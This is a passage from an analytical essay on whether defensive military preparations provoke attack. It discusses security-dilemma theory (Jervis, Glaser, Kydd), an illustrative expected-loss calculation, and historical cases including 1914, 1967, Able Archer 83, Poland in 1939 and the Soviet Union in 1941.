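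People who care about honour can also be prudent about it. Dafoe and colleagues mention President Andrew Jackson, who was famous for his temper but, according to someone close to him, knew "when to get into a passion and when not". A neighbour facing a well-defended border might likewise find it convenient not to take offence. Cho accepts that a provocative measure may still deter an adversary overall, if the evidence of the defender's determination outweighs the anger. In a later paper, Cho and colleagues argue that provocative acts can even be necessary for reaching a peaceful bargain, citing the Agadir crisis of 1911, a confrontation between France and Germany over Morocco.

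Honour is therefore a better reason for a government to avoid ultimatums and boasting than to avoid calling up its reserves. It could call up the same troops with a routine administrative notice, and give the neighbour a way to withdraw without seeming to obey.

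## The case for judging each measure separately, with a worked calculation

A government can call up the same reservists by routine notice or by public ultimatum, and the choice can affect how its neighbour reacts. People who want to judge each measure separately think most defensive decisions offer choices of this kind. They accept that some adversaries exploit weakness and others attack out of fear, but they think whether to build a particular radar station or move a particular tank brigade depends on what the measure would let its owner do and on what the adversary wants and fears.

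### When one state's safety threatens another

Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma can be severe or almost disappear, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether other states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect your own. Jervis separated two aspects of this. The first, which mainly affects arms races, is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival puts into forces that could attack. Suppose the government adds ten brigades, and defence is strong enough that the neighbour needs only six more to feel as safe as before. The government then needs fewer than four more, the neighbour about two, and the race ends after roughly 25 brigades in all. If each side needed twelve brigades to answer ten, the race would speed up until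 one side ran out of money.

The second aspect is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, which matters most in a crisis. In 1914, Europe's generals believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, so the armies rushed to attack. The same governments knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns made attacking a fleet in harbour hopeless, so their navies prepared to defend themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because a delay at sea put less at risk, but it suggests that distrust alone does not make states strike first. The generals were also wrong about the advantage of attacking, because trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured defence on land.

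Telling defensive arms from offensive ones is harder. Diplomats at the disarmament talks between the world wars spent much of their time on it, and some concluded that any weapon could serve either purpose. Jervis sided with the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, who replied that many weapons are clearly one or the other even if the boundary is blurred. Combining the two conditions gives four situations.

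| Situation | What follows | Jervis's example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage, and arms look alike | Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it |
| Defence has the advantage, but arms look alike | States still alarm each other, but can react slowly and may all be fairly safe | Most of history, with fortresses backed by mobile armies |
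| Attack has the advantage, but arms look different | Peaceful states can show their aims, and aggressors give warning, but conquest is possible | Hypothetical: both sides rely on missile submarines that the other can easily hunt |
| Defence has the advantage, and arms look different | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms | The same submarines, if nobody can find them |

Calling up the reserve would be most dangerous in the situation at the top of the table, because the neighbour could not tell whether the troops were coming to defend the border or cross it, and would lose a great deal by waiting to find out. If defence had a large advantage, the neighbour could wait and watch without much risk.

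The scheme is a rough guide at best. Jervis conceded that it does not easily explain why the European powers avoided war in several crises before 1914. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), the political scientist Charles Glaser cites James Fearon's argument that the frequency of war over long historical periods runs counter to the theory's standard predictions. It is also hard to tell which situation a state is in. Early studies of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war suggested that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but later work raised so much doubt that Jervis declined to reach a firm conclusion.

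### Adversaries that are both greedy and afraid

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that the deterrence and spiral models leave out states that are both greedy and insecure. He calls a state greedy if it wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety, and treats its insecurity as a separate matter. The deterrence model assumes a greedy, secure adversary and the spiral model an insecure one that is not greedy, so neither fits a neighbour that wants the port and also fears the reserve.

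Advice drawn from either model could fail against such a neighbour. A large armoured force on the border might deter it from seizing the port, but would also give it a defensive reason to strike. Leaving the border undefended would calm its fears but expose the port. The government would do better with measures that protect the port without threatening the neighbour's territory. Glaser notes that such measures can also suit a government that doesn't know which model applies, so it may not have to work out what kind of adversary it faces before acting.

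In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser returns to the distinction between greedy and insecure states with China and Russia in mind. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but he writes that the solution is "not so simple" if the state is insecure.

A measure can also change who wins arguments inside the adversary's government. In his 1992 article, Glaser treats this as an alternative to the usual idea that leaders learn from their rivals' actions. A new tank brigade on the border may help the hard-liners without changing any minister's opinion, because it seems to prove the hard-liners right. The moderates could answer that the brigade is a response to their own country's earlier threats, but Glaser doubts that they could sustain that argument for long unless the other side soon reciprocated.

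A government should not always choose the measure with the best political effects. Glaser accepts that the military benefits of competing sometimes outweigh the political effects. In an extreme case, the adversary may misread everything so badly that war is unavoidable, and the defender should then concentrate on preparing to fight.

### What a build-up or restraint reveals

At a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a state planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty. Jervis uses the exchange as an example of peaceful leaders assuming that their intentions are obvious.

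Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that a build-up can reasonably increase suspicion even when nobody makes this mistake. In his model, each state is unsure whether the other is greedy, and also unsure whether the other fears it. An invented example shows why the second uncertainty matters. The neighbour thinks there is a 30% chance that the government is greedy. It expects a greedy government to mobilise nine times out of ten. A government that wants only safety would mobilise if it were frightened, and the neighbour puts the chance of that at 50%. Then

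- if the government mobilises, the neighbour should raise its estimate of greed from 30% to about 44%
- if the government holds back, the neighbour should lower it to about 8%.

If the neighbour understood how frightening its sixty thousand troops were, it might expect a peaceful government to mobilise nine times out of ten as well. It would then learn nothing from the call-up, and its estimate would stay at 30%.

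Restraint is persuasive evidence of peaceful intent only if an aggressive government would be reluctant to copy it. Kydd concludes that a concession needs to carry a moderate risk. An aggressor would readily make one with no military value, and a peaceful state could not risk one that left it open to conquest. For example, keeping a ceremonial regiment in barracks would prove nothing, and keeping the whole reserve there might lose the war, but keeping the tanks two days' march from the border, where the neighbour's observers can count them, might be about right.

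Kydd also finds that weak states, and states for which an arms race or war would be very damaging, are especially likely to hold back to show that they are peaceful. But a greedy neighbour would still want the port even if it believed the government was peaceful, so the signal is most useful when the neighbour's main motive is fear.

Glaser warns in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* against the opposite error of assuming the worst whenever a rival's aims are unclear. If the rival would have bought the same weapons whatever its intentions, the purchase is not evidence of greed, and the government should keep its original estimate.

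### Forces that could defend but not invade

In the 1980s, several European researchers tried to design whole armies suited to defence but not to attack. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, were both preparing to answer an invasion with deep counter-attacks, and each could mistake the other's preparations for plans to invade. The researchers' alternatives had names such as non-offensive defence, non-provocative defence and confidence-building defence.

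Lutz Unterseher and a study group in Bonn developed one of the most detailed versions. They proposed covering the likely battlefield with a large network of lightly armed troops, who would know the ground and have several prepared positions. A smaller number of tanks and other mobile units would fight inside the network, relying on it for supplies and support. The Dutch physicist Egbert Boeker compared these units to a spider that is deadly only in its web. A country defended this way would need fewer tanks and would struggle to use them far beyond its own border.

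Boeker, a West German member of parliament and a group of Austrian officers each evaluated the scheme and thought it workable, and computer models at the West German armed forces' university in Munich broadly supported their conclusion. The scheme had not been tested in combat. The proposals may still have had some political influence. Glaser cites Matthew Evangelista's argument that contacts between their supporters and Soviet civilian reformers affected the policy of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced large cuts to Soviet forces in Europe and a more defensive structure for them.

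Critics had good reasons to want some ability to attack. Jervis lists three that could apply even to a peaceful state:

- defence may be too expensive if attack has a great advantage
- the state may have to retake land that it lost early in a war
- it may have promised to help an ally by attacking the ally's enemy.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington went further. He wanted NATO to be ready to answer a Soviet invasion with an offensive into Eastern Europe. Glaser counts him among those who held that NATO's ability to defeat an invasion would not be enough to deter one.

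States can sometimes get a similar result by treaty. In the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was too small to defeat the American navy far from home, and the American navy would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases to attack Japan. Jervis considers this one of the most ambitious attempts to help both sides defend themselves, and at least a temporary success. But the United States still could not defend the Philippines without leaving Japan less able to protect its home islands. By 1941 this problem could not be solved, because Japan wanted Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and a well-defended Philippines would have been a base for cutting Japan's shipping routes.

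### Questions to ask about a measure

A theory of whole eras is of little help to a minister deciding what to do about the sixty thousand troops, but the same ideas suggest some practical questions.

The minister should ask whether the measure could support an attack. Between the wars, a committee of military experts judged that weapons were useful only for defence if they could not move under their own power or could be moved only after a long delay. Fixed guns, minefields and warning systems do well on this test. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery do badly, as does, according to Jervis, almost anything that depends on surprise. But even apparently defensive weapons can help an attacker. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles covering the battlefield. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border,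 the countries of central Europe would realise that France could not come to their aid. So the minister should also ask what the rest of the army could do once the measure was in place.

The next consideration is how long the measure will take to work. A slow project can give the adversary a limited time to attack before the defense is ready. A quick one leaves little time for that, and the government can often postpone it until the warning is clearer.

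Measures differ in how easily the government can reverse them. It can send reservists home within days, but it cannot easily undo a line of concrete forts. Jervis recommends breaking large exchanges into small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it hasn't. The government could call up a fifth of the reserve, propose that the neighbour withdraw ten thousand troops, and decide on the next fifth after seeing the response. The drawback, following Kydd's argument, is that a concession the government can cancel overnight involves little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of peaceful intentions.

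Inspection can show the neighbour that the tanks are still in their depots and give it early warning if they leave. But observers who can confirm that a minefield is defensive can also report where the gaps are. The government might therefore show the type and number of its weapons and conceal their exact positions. Some measures can't be disclosed even in part, because they work only while the adversary is unaware of them.

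The last question is whether the government can reassure its rival while taking the measure. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba in 1962, he also stressed to President Kennedy that the Soviet Union could not successfully attack the United States, and so gave him no reason to strike first. A state can even help its rival feel safer. Around 1960, some American analysts thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. But Jervis saw a danger in too much reassurance, because a neighbour convinced that the government badly needs its cooperation can demand more by threatening to stop cooperating.

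The veto argument applies to this approach too, since an adversary may exaggerate how it would react. The government can limit the problem by asking what the neighbour would gain from carrying out its threat. In deterrence, as Schaub (2009) of the US Air War College describes it, the adversary compares the expected value of complying with that of defying. A neighbour that would be worse off attacking a mobilised border is probably bluffing, unless fear or anger has changed how it weighs the two options.

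### A worked calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. They show how protection and provocation trade off against each other, and are not estimates for any real border. The government's expected loss is

chance of attack × (chance the attack succeeds × loss from defeat + loss from any war).

"Loss from any war" means the deaths and destruction that would follow even if the defence held. Without the reserve, there is a 10% chance of attack and an 80% chance that an attack would succeed. Any war would cause a loss of 20, and defeat would add another 100. The expected loss is 0.1 × (0.8 × 100 + 20) = 10.

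Calling up the reserve cuts the attacker's chance of success to 40%. If the chance of attack stays at 10%, the expected loss falls by 4, to 0.1 × (0.4 × 100 + 20) = 6. But each percentage point that the call-up adds to the chance of attack raises the expected loss by 0.6, so the call-up is worthwhile only if the chance of attack stays below 16.7%.

| Loss from any war | Gain if the chance of attack stays at 10% | Cost of each extra percentage point | Highest chance of attack at which the call-up is worthwhile |
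|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.6 | 16.7% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.4 | 12.9% |
| 900 | 4 | 9.4 | 10.4% |

The gain is the same in every row, because the reserve reduces only the risk of defeat, but the harm from an extra war keeps rising. The worse any war would be, the less a measure can raise the chance of attack before it does more harm than good. If the harm from any war is 900, the reserve reaches that point when it raises the chance of attack by about four-tenths of a percentage point.

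In the bottom row, a measure that lowers the chance of attack by one percentage point saves 9.4, more than twice what the better odds on the battlefield are worth. When war would be ruinous, a measure's value depends almost entirely on whether it makes war more or less likely. Deterrence then matters as much as provocation, so the calculation is not a general argument for restraint.

Measures that reduce the harm from any war can raise the chance of attack by more and still be worthwhile. If shelters cut that harm from 900 to 600 and leave the attacker's chance of success at 80%, they are worthwhile until the chance of attack reaches 14.4%. Between nuclear powers, though, Jervis regards city defences as among the most alarming measures, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is freer to attack.

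The calculation so far ignores the burden of the call-up itself and how the neighbour may adapt. In the case where any war brings a loss of 20, counting the call-up as a loss of 2 lowers the limit from 16.7% to 13.3%. If the neighbour then buys artillery that raises its chance of success from 40% to 60%, the limit falls to 10%, and the call-up is no longer justified if it provokes the neighbour at all. But the artillery would take time to arrive, and calling up the reserve might be worthwhile until then.

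The government may also be unsure whether its neighbour is greedy or frightened. Suppose mobilising would cut the chance of attack by a greedy neighbour from 20% to 5%, but raise the chance of attack by a frightened one from 5% to 25%. Mobilising is then better if the probability that the neighbour is greedy exceeds 37%, leaving out the cost of the call-up and the artillery. If war costs 900 whether or not the government mobilises, the threshold is about 57%. A government that thought the two types equally likely would mobilise in the first case but not in the second.

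### Deciding without the probabilities

One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. No intelligence service can tell a 10% chance of attack from an 11% chance, yet in the example with a ruinous war, that difference determines the result. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish three kinds of imperfect information that can lead to conflict: uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, imperfect observation of its actions, and uncertainty about its beliefs. The government at the border has all three problems. An official who has already decided for or against the reserve can also choose figures that support the decision.

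But if the cost of the call-up is small, the original chance of attack cancels out of the formula, so the government doesn't need to estimate it. With a war loss of 20, mobilising is worthwhile unless it multiplies the chance of attack by more than 1.67, whether the original chance was 2% or 20%. With a war loss of 900, the limit is 1.04. Advisers who disagree about the chance of attack might still agree that a quiet call-up of engineers would not increase it by two-thirds, but they would find it much harder to rule out an increase of 4%.

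The government can also compare versions of the same measure. If two plans protect the port equally well but one would make it easier to invade the neighbour, the other is usually better, whatever the probabilities. The same reasoning favours a force that can survive a surprise attack over one that has to fire first. If a small step would reveal how the neighbour reacts, and waiting a few days would not be fatal, the government can take that step before committing to the rest.

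Sometimes every effective version of a defensive measure will alarm the adversary. The only force able to save the port may be a tank corps that could also attack the neighbour's capital, and the government may have to send it tonight or not at all. The government must then judge whether the neighbour is more likely to be tempted by weakness or frightened into war.

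## Do defensive preparations bring on attack? Three historical cases

People who warn that defensive preparations can start wars usually point to Russia's mobilisation in July 1914, the Egyptian and Israeli build-ups of May 1967, and Able Archer 83, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983. War followed in 1914 and 1967 but not in 1983. The order of events alone is weak evidence of cause, so each case must be judged by whether the preparations changed the other side's plans.

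### Russia's mobilisation in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary, with a promise of German support, decided to crush Serbia. Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector, and its ministers hoped that a show of military readiness would make Austria-Hungary hold back.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum |
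| 26 July | Russia begins a "period preparatory to war", which includes the districts facing Germany |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Tsar Nicholas II approves general mobilisation, cancels it that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II, and allows only a partial one against Austria |
| 30 July | His ministers persuade him to order general mobilisation after all |
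| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop within twelve hours |
| 1 August | Germany mobilises and declares war on Russia |

The partial mobilisation covered four military districts, none of them on the German border. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, hoped it would pressure Austria without alarming Germany. But this milder option was largely impractical. The generals objected that they had no proper plan for mobilising against Austria alone, and that trying it would wreck the railway timetable if they later had to face Germany as well.

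In July 1914, Tsar Nicholas II promised Kaiser Wilhelm II that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria went on. He could have kept that promise, because the Russian army could mobilise and then wait behind its border for weeks. The German army could not wait, because its plan was to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilising and defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia's slower army was ready. Each day that Russia mobilised left Germany less time to defeat France.

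There is evidence that Russia's preparations changed what Germany did. On the evening of 30 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, instructed his ambassador in Vienna to press Austria to accept mediation. Later that night he suspended the instruction, and in a draft explanation he cited the General Staff's reports of military preparations, especially in the east. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark treats the Russian general mobilisation as one of the most momentous decisions of the crisis, and notes that Germany had not yet declared even the preliminary stage of its own. In *The Russian Origins of the First World War* (2011), Sean McMeekin blames Russia more heavily, partly because its secret preparations began before Austria declared war on Serbia.

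Fritz Fischer's *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) put most of the blame for the war on Berlin and began a long line of similar work. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, had told the Kaiser in December 1912 that if war was coming, it should come soon. In the spring of 1914 he told the foreign minister that Russia would finish expanding its army in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it could still win. If that was the main reason for the war, it was a preventive one. In that case, the Russian measure that mattered most was the army expansion due to finish around 1917, and the July mobilisation mainly determined when the war began.

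Bethmann also had a political reason to let Russia mobilise first. He wanted German socialists to see the war as defensive, and he hoped Britain would stay out. On 1 August the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet wrote approvingly in his diary that the government had managed to make Germany look like the victim. The socialists voted to fund the war, but Britain joined it after Germany invaded Belgium. Russia's mobilisation was therefore a useful pretext even for officials who were not afraid of it.

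In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, Marc Trachtenberg (1990) argues that leaders in both capitals understood that Russian general mobilisation would probably mean war, and that the Russians ordered it because they had concluded that war was coming anyway. He rejects the popular view that railway timetables forced statesmen into war.

Jack Snyder (1984) argues in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive* that a call-up was so dangerous, even though the weapons of the time favoured defence, because general staffs preferred offensive plans. In his account, such plans brought them prestige, resources and independence from civilians, and civilian leaders did too little to correct them. Germany could have defended its short, fortified border with France and waited to see what Russia did. Russia's generals had promised France an early attack on East Prussia, so German fears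 of the mobilised army had some basis. If Snyder is right, the same Russian call-up might have led to a long standoff had both armies planned to defend.

War between the great powers might well have come without Russia's mobilisation order of 30 July 1914. Austria was already shelling Belgrade, and Russia would soon have had to abandon Serbia or mobilise. But delaying the order for a few more days of talks would probably have put Russia at little risk. Germany intended to send seven of its eight armies west, so France would have borne most of the danger, although Russian planners could not be sure of this.

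### Egypt, Israel and the Straits of Tiran in 1967

On 13 May 1967 Soviet officials told Egypt, falsely, that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria, Egypt's ally. The next day the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, began moving his army into the Sinai, towards Israel. His stated aim was to deter an attack on Syria, so the move counts as a protective measure. He continued it even after his chief of staff visited Syria and found no sign that Israeli troops were massing.

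Israeli leaders at first thought the move was a show of force, like the one in February 1960, when Nasser sent a large force into Sinai after a clash on the Israeli–Syrian border. Israel quietly mobilised in response, and within weeks both armies went home.

In May 1967 Nasser went further. On 16 May Egypt asked the United Nations force that had patrolled the border since the 1956 war to withdraw, and on 22 May he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran, the only sea route to the Israeli port of Eilat, to Israeli ships. Closing the straits was not a protective measure, because stopping merchant ships did not make an attack on Egypt or Syria less likely to succeed. Israel had warned in 1957 that it would regard armed interference with its shipping there as grounds for self-defence.

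The troop movement helped bring about the closure of the Straits. Once the UN force left, Egyptian soldiers occupied the coast overlooking them. Nasser's Arab rivals had mocked him for hiding behind the UN, and they could now ask why he still let Israeli ships through. A government that considers each step separately may overlook such pressure.

Israel's mobilisation grew in stages and was nearly complete after the closure of the Straits of Tiran. It took so many people out of their jobs that the country could not keep it up for long, so the cabinet had to choose fairly soon between fighting and sending the reservists home. The mobilisation did not bring on an Egyptian attack. *Six Days of War* (Oren, 2002) describes an Egyptian plan to strike in late May, which Nasser called off after American and Soviet warnings. On 2 June he told his commanders to expect an Israeli strike within days,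 but he chose to let Israel fire first so that Egypt would not look like the aggressor.

On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in a few hours. Many Israelis feared annihilation, but it is less clear that their leaders expected an imminent attack. Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff, said the following year that the two divisions Nasser sent into Sinai on 14 May were too few for an offensive, and that both sides knew it. Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian concentrations did not prove Nasser was about to attack. By June, though, Egypt had about seven divisions in Sinai, and Jordan had put its army under Egyptian command. American intelligence still expected Israel to win quickly, whoever struck first.

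The troop movement alone would probably not have led to war. The 1960 crisis is an imperfect comparison because it unfolded almost entirely out of public view, so either side could back down without embarrassment. But that difference is also a reason not to blame the troop movement. In 1967 Nasser added a public challenge that Israel had already said it would resist, and he could have moved the same divisions without it.

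### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised requesting and ordering the use of nuclear weapons. It moved few troops, so it was at most a mild protective measure. But the autumn of 1983 was tense. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020) that the American government kept President Reagan, his vice-president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a drill.

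Part of the Soviet air force went on alert anyway. The fullest account comes from a memorandum by Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces. (The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified records, reported that the department deleted the note from its official history in 2025.) American intelligence found that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had raised their readiness on the evening of 2 November. Each regiment had to arm one squadron and keep it on 30-minute alert, which meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to the whole Soviet force there. One squadron asked to leave off a jamming pod because of an unexpected weight problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading weapons for a real war, in a combination it had never carried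 before.

Perroots read the report on 5 November and told his commander, General Billy Minter, who asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots advised him to wait because the evidence was too weak. In December another report described an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army that had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time.

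An American alert might have been more dangerous than the exercise. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, analysts in Moscow expected a real Western attack to begin from the stage of alert that NATO was simulating that week. If American crews had started arming aircraft, Soviet commanders might have seen it as confirmation of an attack, and the two sides could have developed the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described. A presidential advisory board that reviewed the episode in 1990 called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

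The decision is an awkward example for advocates of restraint, however. Perroots held back because he saw little sign of danger, not because he feared provoking the Soviet Union. With better intelligence, he or another officer might have recommended the alert, and two CIA officials who commented on his memorandum understood this to be one of his worries.

#### The dispute over the danger

The advisory board thought the risk had been serious. It concluded that some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or counter-attack a NATO strike, and that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". In their 1984 estimates, American intelligence analysts had confidently dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda. The board criticised them for explaining away evidence that didn't fit, although it admitted having information they lacked.

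Supporters of this view also dispute that the exercise was routine. The National Security Archive (2013) counted at least four features that earlier versions lacked. A British report from March 1984 mentioned new message formats and a simulated rise from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier exercises had started at general alert. In an analysis of NATO's 1983 exercises, the Soviet General Staff complained that they were difficult to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression.

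Miles argues that war was never close. Drawing on archives in former Warsaw Pact countries and interviews with Soviet officials, he found that the East German military knew the outline of the exercise in advance, and that an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet doctrine required the Politburo, the top leadership body, to take part in any decision to strike pre-emptively. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting about the Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters. Some missile bases did raise their alert level, but their officers thought this was because of the 7 November holiday marking the Bolshevik Revolution.

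This is good evidence that Soviet leaders were not about to attack. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Miles writes that claims of a near-war rely directly or indirectly on Gordievsky. That may be true of claims about panic in Moscow, but American intelligence detected the air alert independently, and Gordievsky knew nothing about it. Miles also writes that the alert ended on 9 November, just when the script turned to nuclear weapons, which would be strange if the Soviet command feared a surprise attack. But elsewhere in the same article he dates the nuclear part of the exercise to 7–11 November. The dates of the whole exercise are also uncertain. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) cites a US Air Force report to dispute the common view that it ran from 2 to 11 November.

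Miles's later article *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2021) cites Robert McFarlane, who was Reagan's national security adviser in 1983. McFarlane recalled that Reagan thought the Soviet leaders were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid in order to intimidate the West, and saw no reason to give way in either case. In his diary for 18 November 1983, however, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. Both sources are evidence of Reagan's views, but neither can establish what Soviet leaders believed.

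The Soviet air alert was real, but its motive is still uncertain. The CIA officials who answered Perroots suggested several possibilities besides fear of an attack, including a struggle over the Soviet leadership and an attempt to nudge Washington towards a softer policy. Nobody has produced evidence that any Soviet leader with the power to order a strike considered doing so. Able Archer is therefore better evidence that an exercise can provoke a counter-alert than that it can provoke a war. The Soviet alert was also a protective measure, and it did not alarm the Americans, largely because they saw little of it at the time.

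### How often wars begin this way

Dan Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, looked for pre-emptive wars among the interstate wars since 1816. He counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected the other side to attack it soon. He found only three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the 1967 war. One reason he gives is that striking first does political damage that often outweighs the military advantage. Nasser's decision to let Israel strike first fits this explanation well.

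Some of these three cases may not show defensive preparations bringing on an attack. China intervened as American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards its border, and an advancing army is not a defensive preparation. In 1967 a blockade followed the troop movement and preceded the war, so the troop movement alone may not have brought on the attack. The First World War belongs on the list only if German leaders were more worried about what Russia might do in August 1914 than about how strong it would be in 1917.

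Reiter's count leaves out preventive wars. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* finds that preemptive and preventive wars together make up between 19% and 33% of the 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, depending on the classification, with a best estimate of 29%, or about 23 wars. If the two counts use roughly comparable definitions, fear of future weakness has started many more wars than fear of an imminent attack. Slow defensive projects, such as the two-year line of fortifications in the earlier example, could contribute to preventive wars. But a state may also fear a rival's growing economy or new offensive weapons, so defensive measures caused far fewer than 23 wars.

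Lists of wars also omit preparations that ended quietly, as in 1960, and those that discouraged an attack, so they cannot show how likely a particular call-up is to lead to war. If governments tend to hold back when the danger is greatest, the preparations most likely to cause a war will seldom take place, and the lists will make provocation look less dangerous than it is.

None of these cases clearly shows a purely defensive step leading a state that was content with peace to attack. July 1914 comes closest, because Russia's preparations helped end a German attempt at mediation and triggered a German war plan that could not be delayed. But the mobilised Russian army was meant to attack as well as defend, and Germany's most senior general already preferred war soon to war later.

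The danger in 1914 and 1967 came from several conditions occurring together. Each attacker expected a large advantage from moving first and thought it could win. Each was also short of time. Germany's plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready, and Israel could not keep its reserves mobilised for long. In both years the preparations also accompanied a more direct challenge, Austria's attack on Serbia in 1914 and Egypt's closing of the Straits in 1967. In 1960, when Egypt moved its troops without closing the Straits and neither government made a public issue of it, Israel had no comparable reason to strike.

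## What happened to states that held back

The best-known cases suggest that forgoing defensive preparations does not make a threatened government safer. Poland in 1939, the Soviet Union in 1941, Israel in 1973 and Ukraine in 2014 all put off or refused a protective step, and in each case the adversary attacked or took territory anyway.

The political scientist Richard Betts compared many such cases in *Surprise Attack* (1982) and found that the victims had usually received some warning, and that surprise succeeded because their leaders disbelieved it or reacted too slowly. Fear of provoking the enemy was a recurring reason for delay, but leaders also hesitated because earlier alarms had been false, alerts were expensive, or they thought diplomacy might still work. These reasons reinforce one another, since a minister who puts the chance of attack at 5% will worry more about provoking one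 than a minister who puts it at 90%. To blame a disaster on fear of provocation, a historian needs evidence that this fear, rather than disbelief, kept the government from acting, and that acting sooner would have helped.

### Poland, August 1939

By late August 1939 Poland had quietly called up much of its army by sending notices to individual reservists. General mobilisation required posters across the country, which Germany could not miss. The government ordered general mobilisation on 29 August, a day after German troops occupied Slovakia. According to *POLAND'S FORCES*, a British Official Wireless government news bulletin of 1 September, the British and French ambassadors immediately warned that the decision might seriously affect their governments' last diplomatic efforts. Poland withdrew the order that day and issued it again on 30 August, with the 31st as the first day of mobilisation.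 Germany invaded at dawn on 1 September.

The fear of provoking Germany was mainly British and French. Earlier in August the Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, had assured the British ambassador that Polish troops had strict orders to avoid provocative action. In a telegram reproduced by the history site WW2DB, the ambassador reported that Beck seemed to need no warning, but that he and his French colleague had warned Beck anyway. Poland probably complied because it could not risk offending the two allies it depended on.

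Poland did gain something by complying. Another newspaper printed the same bulletin under the headline *NO PROVOCATION*, and the British government could present the delay as proof that Poland had not started the war. But Britain had signed a treaty on 25 August to defend Poland, so a Polish mobilisation four days later would probably not have kept Britain out.

Polish restraint also had little chance of changing Hitler's mind. In April he had told his armed forces to be ready to attack at any time from 1 September, and on 22 August he told his commanders that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war, whether or not it was plausible. He postponed the invasion once, on 25 August, after learning that Britain had signed a treaty with Poland and that Italy would not fight. Both pieces of news made the war look harder to win, which fits the deterrence model better than the spiral model.

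Cancelling the order delayed Poland's mobilisation by about a day and confused reservists who were already on their way. A common estimate is that Poland had mobilised about 70% of its planned forces when the Germans attacked, and many units were still forming or travelling. Another day would have put more of them in position, but it would hardly have saved a country that faced a much stronger German army in the west and, from 17 September, a Soviet invasion from the east. Starting general mobilisation a week or two earlier might have made more difference, but the ambassadors' intervention on 29 August explains only the last day of the delay.

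### The Soviet Union, June 1941

The evidence that Stalin himself was afraid of provoking Germany is much better. In mid-June 1941 the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, and the chief of the General Staff, Georgy Zhukov, asked him to put the troops on the western border on full alert. According to Zhukov's memoirs, Stalin replied that this would mean war. He would have been roughly right about the Germany of 1914, whose war plan left no time to wait once Russia mobilised.

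On the night of 21 June the two generals returned with news that a German sergeant-major had deserted and said the attack would begin in the morning. According to the military historian Earl Ziemke, the draft order they brought would have sent the leading troops to their positions on the border. Stalin objected that the Germans might have sent the deserter to provoke that reaction. He replaced the order with a warning to expect "provocative actions" and possible sudden blows, and to take no other measures without special orders.

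Stalin used "provocation" to mean a trick to draw the Soviet Union into a war. He suspected that German generals might stage an incident without Hitler's approval, or that Britain was spreading false warnings to turn him against Germany.

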